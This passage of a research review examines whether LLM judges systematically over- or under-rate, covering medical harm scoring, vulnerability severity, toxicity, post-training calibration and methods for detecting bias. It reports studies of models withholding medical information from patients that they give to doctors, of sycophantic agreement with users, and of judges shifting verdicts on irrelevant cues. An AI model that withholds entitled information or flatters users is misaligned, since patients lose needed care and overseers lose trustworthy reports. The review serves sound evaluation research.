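| Claude Opus 4.6, structured evaluation | 767 | −0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judge's rubric | 343 | −0.50 |
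| GPT-5.2, judge's rubric | 356 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, judge's rubric | 358 | less than 0.01 either way |
| First physician, judge's rubric | 100 | −0.01 |
| Second physician, judge's rubric | 100 | +0.10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave scores half a point higher than the main judge did with the same rubric. The change of model may therefore account for about half of the 0.91 gap, and the change of procedure for the rest. The limit of 1 alone can't explain why the judge gave so many zeros, since the judge could still have given a 1.

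None of these references is the true amount of harm. The main judge is close to unbiased if the aim is to apply the rubric as a doctor would, but far too lenient if the aim is to check that the patient received everything on the list. Agreement with the physicians can't settle which aim is right, because they followed the same rubric as the judge and would share any fault in it. A stronger test would be to have physicians score the replies against the list of actions, or without any rubric. The study's registered plan included a check of the structured evaluation against physicians, but Gringras did not carry it out. Only seven replies have a full set of scores. On those, the structured evaluation averaged 1.43, the main judge 0.29, and the physicians 0.14 and 0.00.

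The choice of reference also affects the study's main finding, that models withhold information from patients that they give to doctors. When Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own replies, its omission harm was 0.65 points higher for patients than for doctors, but the difference was 0.06 by the main judge's scores. For Llama 4 Maverick, the difference was larger by the main judge's scores (0.83) than in the structured evaluation (0.38).

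The study has other weaknesses. Gringras wrote the scenarios, the reference answers and the rubrics, and was also the first of the two physicians. No guideline supports the ten-day schedule in the reference answer to the alprazolam case, so some doctors might defend the refusal. Most of the structured scores come from a pilot run that the registered plan had excluded. For another 245 replies, only the omission scores survive, so nobody can check the reasons for them. The 86.6% figure doesn't apply to ordinary medical questions, because the scenarios were designed to provoke caution.

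### Software vulnerabilities

Security teams rate flaws in software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor makes eight judgements:

- where the attacker has to be, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and whether a victim has to do something
- whether the damage reaches beyond what the vulnerable component's own security authority controls, which CVSS calls scope
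- how badly the attack affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or services

A fixed formula turns the eight answers into a score. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, had eight models score 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays outside researchers for finding flaws. They compared the models' scores with those that the researcher and the software's vendor had agreed on. Across 30 combinations of model and prompt, the models over-rated 45.4% to 91.0% of the reports and under-rated 7.2% to 47.9%. The most accurate combination had a mean absolute error of 1.58 points. They do not report signed offsets in points because some of the small models gave scores outside the 0–10 range.

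The errors therefore lean upwards overall, but not equally for every model and prompt. The combination that under-rated 47.9% of the reports can't have over-rated more than 52.1%, so its errors were close to balanced.

The models were least accurate on low-severity reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 correctly. As with the mildest cases in triage, almost any error on these reports has to be an over-rating. But seven of the eight models also rated too many reports High, up to 123 instead of 77, and errors in that category could have gone in either direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated 46 reports Critical, close to the correct number of 43, while Qwen2.5 7B rated only two Critical. Qwen must therefore have under-rated nearly all of the worst flaws while over-rating the mildest, a pattern called range compression.

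Feng and colleagues read the models' explanations for four reports to find out where the extra points came from. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and it also mentioned what the attacker might do next. The agreed score counted no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable rating scored the loss of confidentiality as High, treating a possible later attack as if it had happened.

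Missing information also raised scores. The models often described a report as incomplete and then scored it as if the worst case were true. A low score requires ruling out every plausible route to serious damage, which few reports do, while a single such route is enough for a high score.

The models also misread scope. The CVSS specification describes a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all of a computer's system files. It rates the scope as unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same security authority. All eight models answered that the scope had changed, apparently because the damage was so extensive. These explanations fit the models' tendency to rate too high, but a handful of cases is too few to determine how much each one contributes.

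The agreed scores may themselves be too high, since researchers usually earn more for a more serious flaw. If so, the models over-rate severity by more than the results show. Feng and colleagues took three of the four reports whose explanations they had read, added a new one, and compared Huntr's scores with those of the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue. The scores differed for three of these four reports. For a missing password check when a user changes an email address, Huntr's score was 8.1 and the NVD's was 3.5. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the eight in the main test, gave this flaw 6.1, which is 2.0 points too low if Huntr's score is the reference and 2.6 too high if the NVD's is.

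Evidence on newer models is limited. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's effort to find flaws in widely used software. In an update on the project, Anthropic reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview rated high or critical. The reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real flaws and 1,094 as high or critical. The model had therefore overrated the severity of about 31% of the real flaws.

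The reviewers checked only findings that the model had rated high, so the apparent over-rating may not reflect an overall lean. A judge with random errors and no overall lean would also rate its highest-scored items too high on average, because of regression to the mean. The sample also excludes any serious flaw that the model rated low. According to Anthropic (2026), outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 94.2% as real. This larger figure shows that the model rarely reports a flaw that doesn't exist, but it doesn't measure whether the model rates severity correctly.

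Combining several models may not help much. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, tested five families of models on more than 31,000 published vulnerabilities. The models got many of the same ones wrong, and combining their answers improved the results only slightly. The study measured accuracy, not whether scores were too high or too low, but pooling scores doesn't cancel out errors that the models share.

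### Toxic and hateful language

People disagree about what counts as toxic, so a human reference score for toxicity needs many raters. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, collected 15 human ratings for each of 521 machine-written sentences, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten recent models rated the same sentences with three prompts and four rating scales, making 120 judges, one for each combination of model, prompt and scale.

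The offsets were small, with an average absolute size of 0.16 points, or less than 3% of the range. Some models tended to rate too high and others too low, and each generally erred in the same direction when rating how positive or negative a sentence was. Ratings of individual sentences were less reliable, with an average absolute error of more than half a point for 83% of the judges.

A rating scale from −3 to 3 caused much of the over-rating. After conversion to the 1–7 scale, the judges' scores from it were 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as moderately toxic. A harmless sentence that gets a 0 for being neutral becomes a 4 after conversion, when it should be a 1. Prompts that spelled out the meaning of each score reduced the problem. Among the other scales, changing the numbers moved the judges' offsets by only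 0.07 points on average.

Two older programs for detecting toxic text, Perspective API and Detoxify, under-rated the sentences by 0.82 and 1.03 points. Some of that may come from the conversion, at least for Perspective, which outputs the probability that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is.

The study can't show how models rate the worst material, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff left out the most toxic sentences to protect the raters.

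Models' bias is more consistent when they rate hate speech. All nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested rated comments as having hateful features more readily than the median human rater did. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for a hateful rating (correlation 0.52). Newer models may therefore over-rate hate speech less, although capability explains only about a quarter of the variation in threshold between models.

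The threshold also changed with the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the questions about genocide and violence first instead of last, most of the nine models rated comments as less hateful, and the shift was statistically significant for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by almost half. All nine models also rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general threshold predicted, while most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted.

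Models can appear to compress a harm scale when compared with individual people but not when compared with a panel's average. *StereoTales* (2026) compared 23 models with human raters on the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypes. Individual people used the top of the scale more freely than individual models did. But when the researchers averaged the ratings for each stereotype, the human averages were closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.59 compared with 0.76 for the models. People disagreed more than models about which stereotypes were harmful, so averaging pulled their scores towards the middle.

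### Rare harm and false alarms

When harm is rare, even a very good judge can greatly overstate how common it is. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a judge flags every harmful one but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 100 messages correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about one flag in six would be right, and it would estimate the harmful share at about 6% instead of 1%.

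The table shows the same judge at different rates of harm.

| Truly harmful | Flagged as harmful | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 69% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 29% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

This judge looks almost perfect on a test set that is half harmful, but most of its flags are wrong in a stream of ordinary messages. It flags 6.9% of replies from a chatbot that gives harmful replies 2% of the time, and 5.95% from one that does so 1% of the time. The first chatbot therefore appears only slightly worse, even though it gives harmful replies twice as often.

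Actual false-alarm rates can be much higher than 5%. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, general-purpose models flagged an average of 32.9% of the harmless items. If 1% of messages were harmful, a judge with that false-alarm rate that caught every harmful message would flag about 34% of all messages. Ordinary messages probably include fewer borderline cases than a benchmark does, so the rate in use may be lower. Four models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms, but they could miss more harm of kinds they weren't designed to detect.

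A judge can also flag too many messages overall and still miss many of the dangerous ones. If the judge with the 5% false-alarm rate missed half of the harmful messages, it would still flag 5.45% of the stream, more than five times the true share. An analyst can estimate both error rates from human labels for a sample of messages and correct the total, but the harmful messages that the judge missed would still go through.

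## Why does a model lean one way?

Most of the studies above measured a lean without testing what caused it. To test a cause, a researcher has to change one thing, such as the model's training or the wording of the question, keep the items the same, and see whether the signed error changes. Few experiments do exactly that, but several come close and measure something related, such as how tightly a judge's scores cluster or how confident the judge is.

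### Post-training

A developer first trains a base model to continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in two main stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers what people or an automated scorer prefer. Almost every judge has gone through both stages, so a habit that comes from post-training could appear in nearly all of them.

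In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after post-training. The models rated 1,000 translations for each of seven language pairs on a scale from 0 to 9, and they averaged ten answers per translation. The base models' scores varied widely. The post-trained models' scores clustered around 8 for most language pairs, although the human scores for those pairs had quite different distributions. The exceptions were translations from Nepali and Sinhala, which probably make up little of the post-training data.

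Sato and colleagues measured the crowding by the kurtosis of the scores, which is high when most scores sit close together and a few lie far away. In their version, a bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If a judge gave an 8 to 99 out of 100 translations and a different score to the last one, the kurtosis would be 95. For translations from English to German, post-training raised the kurtosis of Gemma's scores from 0.27 to 128, compared with 1.48 for the human scores.

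Gemma's German result is the extreme case. Kurtosis rose in only 15 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair: all seven for Gemma, five for Mistral, two for Llama and one for Qwen. It rose in all 12 combinations in a second task, rating corrections to ungrammatical sentences. Kurtosis can also fail to show that scores are crowded together. If a judge gave half the translations a 7 and half an 8, the kurtosis would be −2, the lowest possible value.

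Crowded scores did not usually make the post-trained models worse judges. Their scores correlated better with human scores than the base models' did in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, and all four exceptions involved Gemma. The base models' wide spread may partly have been noise, since they follow instructions poorly. Even if their answers were nearly random, averaging ten of them would produce a rough bell curve.

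The study doesn't report offsets, and the crowding of scores alone doesn't determine them. A judge that gives every translation an 8 is two points too lenient if people rate the translations 6 on average, but unbiased on average if people's ratings average 8. Such a judge must over-rate the worst translations by a lot and can under-rate the best by only one point. That would fit the peer-review results, where models gave weak and strong papers nearly the same fairly high scores.

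Other preferences barely change in post-training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each later stage. At each stage the model wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. The stories became more predictable after the base stage. Measured with another family's base model, the trained Zephyr models' stories were about 24% less surprising per token (a word or part of a word) than the Zephyr base model's, and the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than their base model's.

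A model that writes predictably may not reward predictable writing. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked trained judges which story was better, no judge's preference for the more predictable one had grown by even one percentage point. However, the data are also consistent with growth of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most.

Training changed how the judges responded to length, and the direction of the change depended on the question. When asked which story was more creative, the trained judges in both families favoured longer stories more than their base models did. When asked which story was better, the trained OLMo-2 judges favoured shorter stories more strongly than their base models did. The judges were always choosing between two texts, so these results can't show whether training made them lenient or harsh.

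Updates to commercial models also shift scores in both directions, as in Sunkavalli's audit, but an update can change the base model and the post-training at the same time.

### Overconfidence

A judge may accept wrong answers because it overestimates how likely they are to be right. A model's confidence is well calibrated if, among the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right, 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

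*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured calibration error in six open models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The smaller Gemma 3 model changed most, with its accuracy rising from 49% to 58% and its calibration error from 6 points to 42.

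In a second experiment, which was closer to judging, the researchers showed the models each of a question's four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. When the models stated a percentage, the average calibration error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the post-trained models in the chat format. When the researchers used the probability that the model would answer "true", the error was 10 points before post-training and 29 after. All six models were worse after post-training by both measures.

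The share of correct options shows which way the model leans, even though the calibration error has no sign. Only a quarter of the options were correct, so underconfidence could account for at most 25 of the 61 points. Overconfidence must account for at least 36, much of it in wrong options, so a judge like this is lenient, at least on multiple-choice answers.

The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Most judges receive the work they grade in the user's message, so this effect matters mainly when a model grades its own reply in the same conversation.

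Preference training may harm calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares a base model with two versions of it, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The first two models were better calibrated, and the third was significantly miscalibrated. The proposed explanation is that the training stages minimize different quantities. If an answer is right 70% of the time, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning give the lowest average penalty when the model assigns it a probability of 70%. Preference training widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, and its objective doesn't reward accurate probabilities in this way.

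Another proposed cause is the way developers test their models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. That explains why a model might answer too confidently, but it doesn't show that the model will mark too generously.

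A judge that is too sure an answer is right passes too many answers. Overconfidence in its own verdicts may instead make its scores more extreme, both high and low. The multiple-choice experiments measured overconfidence in answers, so they are relevant to leniency in checking answers but provide little evidence about harsh essay marking.

### Agreeableness

Jain and colleagues use "agreeableness" only as a name for a pattern of errors, high sensitivity with low specificity, in judges that accepted nearly all programming feedback. The word suggests that the judges were reluctant to criticize, but a judge that failed to see the mistakes would produce the same pattern.

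There is good evidence that models are agreeable in conversation, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks to trace it through the training of three open models. The table gives the average percentage of sycophantic responses across the three models.

| Behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
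|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging a user who wants advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy was mostly in place before that stage. Preference training raised it in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points. If sycophancy does make judges lenient, changing only the preference data would therefore do little to prevent that leniency.

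None of these benchmarks involves grading. A user who states an opinion gives the model something to agree with, whereas a grading prompt usually contains only a rubric and the work. To test whether a model's tendency to agree affects its grades, an experiment has to change that tendency and see whether the grades change too.

*Persona Matters* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which researchers steered three models towards or away from particular personality traits by adding a fixed pattern to the numbers inside each model while it ran. The steered models then marked 4,500 simulated student answers. Positive traits raised the grades and negative traits lowered them, by about the same amount for every type of student, so the effect resembled an offset.

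The shifts were small in the two Qwen models and 2.5 to 3 times larger on language-arts tasks than on science tasks. In one model, the gap between the most and least generous personas was 0.338 for an essay about censorship but only 0.021 for a question about cell membranes. A judge's disposition seems to have little effect on the grade when the rubric is precise.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), several models debated a question and a judge settled it. Telling the judge to be more or less sycophantic, across eight levels, barely changed the accuracy of the outcome. But accuracy, like percent agreement, doesn't show which way a judge leans. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that judges soften their verdicts when told what the consequences will be.

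An agreeable disposition can therefore shift grades, but no experiment here shows that it causes the leniency of an unsteered judge. It also can't explain why so many models mark essays harshly.

### Reading a score from probabilities

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each digit on the scale. The software can take the most likely digit or average the digits, weighted by their probabilities. This invented example shows how the two methods differ for a judge that favours 4.

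| Essay | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.10 |
| Teacher gives 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.78 |
| Teacher gives 5 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.27 |

For the first essay, the weighted average is

(1 × 0.10) + (2 × 0.20) + (3 × 0.25) + (4 × 0.40) + (5 × 0.05) = 3.10

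The most likely score is the same for all three essays, and its offset is +0.33. The weighted averages rank the essays correctly, and their offset is +0.05. With the same prompt and essays, the model is therefore lenient by the first method and nearly neutral by the second, although both methods over-rate the weakest essay by at least a point.

The weighted average can be more biased than the most likely score. Suppose a model rates a healthy person on one PHQ-8 symptom and gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. The most likely score is 0, which is correct, but the weighted average is 0.7. If all eight symptoms have the same probabilities, the most likely scores add up to 0 and the weighted averages add up to 5.6. When the correct score is the lowest on the scale, any probability given to other scores raises the average, and when it is the highest, the average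 falls.

Temperature matters for the same reason. At temperature 0, a model gives its most likely score. At temperature 1, it samples a score from its probabilities, so its mean score over many calls approaches the weighted average. The difference can be small, as it was in Sunkavalli's audit.

Averaging also can't spread out scores if the model puts nearly all its probability on one number. Sato and colleagues averaged ten draws per translation, which approximates a weighted average, and still found that the scores were heavily crowded together.

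The choice between a stated number and a probability can matter more. In the multiple-choice experiment, the post-trained models' calibration error was 61 points for their stated percentages but 29 for the probability of "true". Someone who relied on the stated percentages would think the judge far more credulous than someone who relied on the probabilities.

### Favourite numbers and scale labels

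Judges also favour particular scores, which differ between models. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score answers from 1 to 5 on four benchmarks. On the two benchmarks with human scores, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers. GPT-4o and Mistral Small favoured 4, and Mistral Small gave it more often than the human raters did.

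When a judge model favours one number, the direction of its bias depends on what it is scoring. A preference for 4 makes it score bad answers too high and excellent ones slightly too low. On a scale where 4 means severe illness, the same preference would make it rate most patients as sicker than they are.

The researchers then replaced the digits with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals, leaving the descriptions of the scores unchanged. Between 16% and 52% of individual scores changed, depending on the model, benchmark and label. Yet the share of each score stayed roughly the same, except for the smallest model, Qwen3 8B. In the other models, upward and downward changes must have nearly cancelled out, so the new labels made individual scores unreliable without moving the offset much. In Lin's depression study, by contrast, reversing the answer letters changed the share of people flagged.

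The range of the scale can also affect crowding. For the English-to-German translations, Sato and colleagues found that asking for a score from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 9 reduced the kurtosis from 128 to 72 for Gemma and from 53 to 12 for Mistral, but raised it slightly for Qwen. The narrower scale didn't reliably improve agreement with people.

It is still unclear why a model gives one particular score more often than others, and Li and colleagues leave the cause open. That number may appear more often next to ratings in the training data, or post-training may reinforce a safe, fairly positive score. Sato and colleagues found that three of their four models gave their most common score more often when the text was easier to predict. The correlations were weak, from −0.19 to −0.31, but they suggest that this score may partly be a default for text that reads smoothly.

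### Missed faults and literal wording

A judge can't penalize a fault that it doesn't detect. For example, a teacher might start each essay at 5 and subtract a point for every fault, while a judge uses the same rule but notices only half of the faults. An essay with four faults would get a 1 from the teacher and a 3 from the judge, but a faultless essay would get a 5 from both. The judge is therefore lenient overall, and most lenient towards the weakest essays.

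If the judge also raises one false objection to every essay, the essay with four faults gets a 2 and the faultless one gets a 4, as they would from Judge C. A judge that misses faults and raises false objections can therefore look reluctant to use the ends of the scale even if it isn't. No study here has tested whether these errors explain the compression in essay marks.

Judges miss some faults that people would find obvious. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge two stories, one that answered the prompt and one written for a different prompt, and asked which was the better response. The judges chose the right one only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did much better with incomplete stories, preferring a full story to its first sentence at least 95% of the time. The base models also had trouble spotting off-topic stories, so post-training can't be the only cause.

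The wording of a criterion can change what a judge rewards. In another test, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired each story with a copy that had its words in random order. When asked which was "better", every judge picked the real story in at least 88% of pairs. When asked which was "more creative", the Zephyr model with supervised fine-tuning picked the scrambled copy 87% of the time. The researchers think it took "creative" to mean "unusual", which would favor scrambled text.

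Most of the other trained judges failed in a different way, mostly choosing whichever text came first. Only the two base models passed the test with "creative". The researchers rechecked two judges with the question in the chat format and the results changed little, so the word "creative" was responsible.

A judge can also follow a criterion too faithfully, as one may have done with the cap on harm scores in *IatroBench*. Two judges may read the same rubric differently.

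### Copied numbers

A judge can return a number from the prompt as its score. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found this in a pilot study of six cases. Each case included the patient's own pain rating, from 7 to 10 out of 10, and the models had to assess the patient's true pain. Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B returned the patient's number in all 240 of their responses. Gemma 3 12B did so in 83.3% of its responses and Ministral 3 14B in 60.8%.

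The researchers then replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing or lying still in a dark room. Average scores fell by 0.6 to 1.4 points, and each model used only two to four different scores. Llama's score for each case was the same every time. The researchers could not tell from the new scores which version was more accurate, because the cases had no independent pain rating.

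Copying the patient's own rating is harmless if that rating is the reference score, although the model then adds no information. If the model is meant to check the patient's rating, or an earlier assessor's, copying reproduces any bias in it. Whether the model then scores too high or too low depends on who gave the rating.

The score given to one answer can also influence how a judge rates another. Li and colleagues added a scored example answer to the prompt. When the example's score was between 1 and 4, several judges, especially DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models, tended to give the new answer a similar score. An example scored 5 didn't pull scores towards 5 in the same way, and the judges agreed most with human raters when given that example. This may be because a full-mark answer shows what a good response contains.

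### Expectations about a typical case

When the evidence about a case is thin, a rater has to fall back on some idea of a typical one. A simple way to write this is

rating = w × evidence + (1 − w) × expectation

where w is the weight on the evidence. Suppose a person's true PHQ-8 total is 3 and the rater expects a total of 7. With w = 0.75 the rating is 4, and with w = 0.25 it is 6. The rater over-rates anyone below 7 and under-rates anyone above it, more strongly the less it has to go on.

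Researchers can test a model's expectations by having it simulate patients. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four inexpensive models complete the PHQ-8 as people from 120 demographic groups and told them to reflect how common the symptoms really are. In the simulated population, 18.2% screened positive for depression, compared with 7.5% of American adults in a national health survey.

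The simulated patients didn't represent the country's population, because every combination of race, gender identity, income and relationship status had equal weight and half of the patients were transgender. But when Keough compared only cisgender patients with matching groups in the survey, each group's average was still 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. White simulated patients, for example, averaged about 7.2 points, compared with 2.9 in the survey.

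Depression has become more common since the survey years that Keough used, 2005 to 2018, so the smallest excess shrinks from 2.8 to 1.8 points when the comparison uses figures from 2021 to 2023. The models also produced no severe cases in 14,400 responses. Their typical case was mild or moderate depression, whereas most real people have few symptoms and a few have many.

Models also overstate severity when they simulate patients with eating disorders. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave six models five published cases without their questionnaire scores, and had the models answer the questionnaire as those patients. The models' scores were 0.7 to 1.8 points too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 6.

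Nearly all of the error was in the milder cases. The models averaged 5.3 for the most severe patient, whose own score was 5.25, but 4.9 for the mildest, whose own score was 2.64. A true difference of 2.6 points shrank to 0.4. When four models played a healthy person instead, the scores fell close to the bottom of the scale, so the models weren't simply giving high scores regardless of the case. They seem to treat anyone with an eating disorder as severely ill.

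Neither study shows that the expectations models display when inventing patients also affect their ratings of real people. Lin's depression results fit the idea, because nearly all the models flagged fewer people when told to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent. A more direct test would have the same models simulate and rate patients, then check whether those that invent the most depressed patients also over-rate real patients the most.

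### Which causes have experiments shown?

The evidence is strongest for causes in the prompt, because researchers can change a word or a number there and keep everything else the same. Experiments have shown that the name of a criterion can reverse a judge's choice and that a score attached to an example can pull other scores towards it. The evidence that models copy pain ratings is almost as clear, although the pilot didn't try different numbers in the same case. The effect of the read-out method follows from arithmetic, but its usual size is unknown.

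Steering a model's internals has shown that changing its disposition can raise or lower the grades it gives. Post-training is known to change calibration and, in some models, how tightly scores cluster. None of these studies compared a model's offset from human scores before and after post-training, so an effect on leniency is only plausible. Outsiders can't run that comparison on the leading commercial models because their base versions aren't public.

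Missed faults and expectations about typical cases are also plausible causes of an offset, but they are untested. Either could explain why a judge is lenient on one set of items and harsh on another, whereas agreeableness would make it lenient everywhere. Several causes may act on the same judge, and some may partly cancel each other out.

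## Can a lean be found without human ratings?

A lean can be found only in part without human ratings. Without them or some other outside standard, nobody can tell a lean that all the judges share from a real difference in the work. Suppose three judges each give a set of essays an average of 3.2 out of 5. The essays may deserve 3.2, or they may deserve 3.7 and all three judges may be half a point harsh. The scores would be the same either way, and adding a fourth judge with the same lean would not help to tell which is true.

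Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove an equivalent result for yes/no verdicts. If the judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, their verdicts are compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%. The proof uses judges whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, because such judges could produce any pattern of verdicts at any true rate. It doesn't help to assume that positive items get at least as many positive verdicts as negative items do, since equal numbers satisfy that assumption.

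The checks below get further only where they add some knowledge or assumption of their own.

### Planted changes

A tester can find a lean without human ratings by building items whose correct score is known in advance. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten points. Every answer contained a random selection of the points, and sentences that made different claims on the same subject replaced about two thirds of the missing ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked each answer for each point. In the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked 0.1% of those present, so it was lenient by an average of 0.46 points out of ten.

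The size of such an offset depends on how well the tester hides the faults. On an easier version of the same test, scores from judges in the same model family correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 with the correct totals. The result applies to real answers only if their faults are about as hard to spot.

The opposite test changes something that shouldn't affect the score, as Lin did by reversing the answer letters. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10 with and without seven kinds of irrelevant cue. Most cues had a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful and another that 87% had found it unhelpful. The answer itself stayed the same, so any consistent change in the score is an error.

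| Judge | Average score without a cue | Change with favourable cues | Change with unfavourable cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71 | +0.24 | −0.85 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.53 | +0.18 | −0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.61 | +0.15 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.48 | +0.10 | −0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.39 | +0.08 | −0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.42 | +0.07 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.27 | +0.02 | −0.36 |

Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's scores, while favourable ones barely raised them. The favourable column overstates the rise because it leaves out two kinds of cue that had the opposite effect. For example, telling Llama 3.1 8B that most reviewers liked an answer lowered the score it gave by almost half a point.

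These judges are too harsh on answers that carry an unfavourable cue, compared with their own scores for the same answers without it. This comparison doesn't show whether the original scores were right. Xu and colleagues also found that strict scoring instructions lowered the average score from about 8.5, under ordinary instructions, to about 5.5. Whatever the correct average is for the same answers, at least one of the two is wrong by 1.5 points or more.

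### Comparing judges

The same reasoning applies when two judges score the same work. For *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) wrote 40 cases about choosing devices, such as stents, to treat diseased blood vessels. Four models answered them, and two of the four also marked all the answers. The rubric had six criteria worth up to 2 points each, so each model could earn up to 480 points across the 40 cases.

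| Model that answered | Claude Sonnet 4.6's total | GPT-4o's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 | −46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 | +5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 | −158 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 | +31 |

GPT-4o gave lower totals on average, but not to every model. According to the paper's text, both judges gave Gemini 63% of the points or less, but in these totals Claude gave it about 90%.

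Whatever the correct total is, at least one of Gemini's two totals must be wrong by 79 points or more, but we can't tell which from the totals alone. Dinc and Ardic left out human scoring because they were studying disagreement, not accuracy. They trace much of the gap to 15 answers in which Gemini had mixed up the cases. Claude gave credit for sound reasoning even when it concerned the wrong patient, whereas GPT-4o gave such answers almost no credit. Dinc and Ardic consider both approaches defensible.

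Claude's approach is hard to defend on some criteria. It gave Gemini 79 of 80 points for matching the device to the patient's anatomy, but Gemini could have scored at most 50 if the 15 mixed-up answers had earned nothing. Showing this requires knowing which patient each answer was about, which is itself a small outside standard.

Agreement between judges can completely hide a lean they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three LLM judges and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text, on seven sets of items with graded human scores. On six of the seven, all four scored below the human raters on average. For essays by learners of English, 36% of the human scores were in the top two levels, but no judge put more than 4.2% of the essays there. Rounding explains part of that gap, since nearly half of the human scores were averages halfway between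 two levels and were rounded up.

### Estimating error rates from verdicts alone

Medical researchers often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. They use latent class models to estimate each test's accuracy from the pattern of results, and the same method can be applied to judges.

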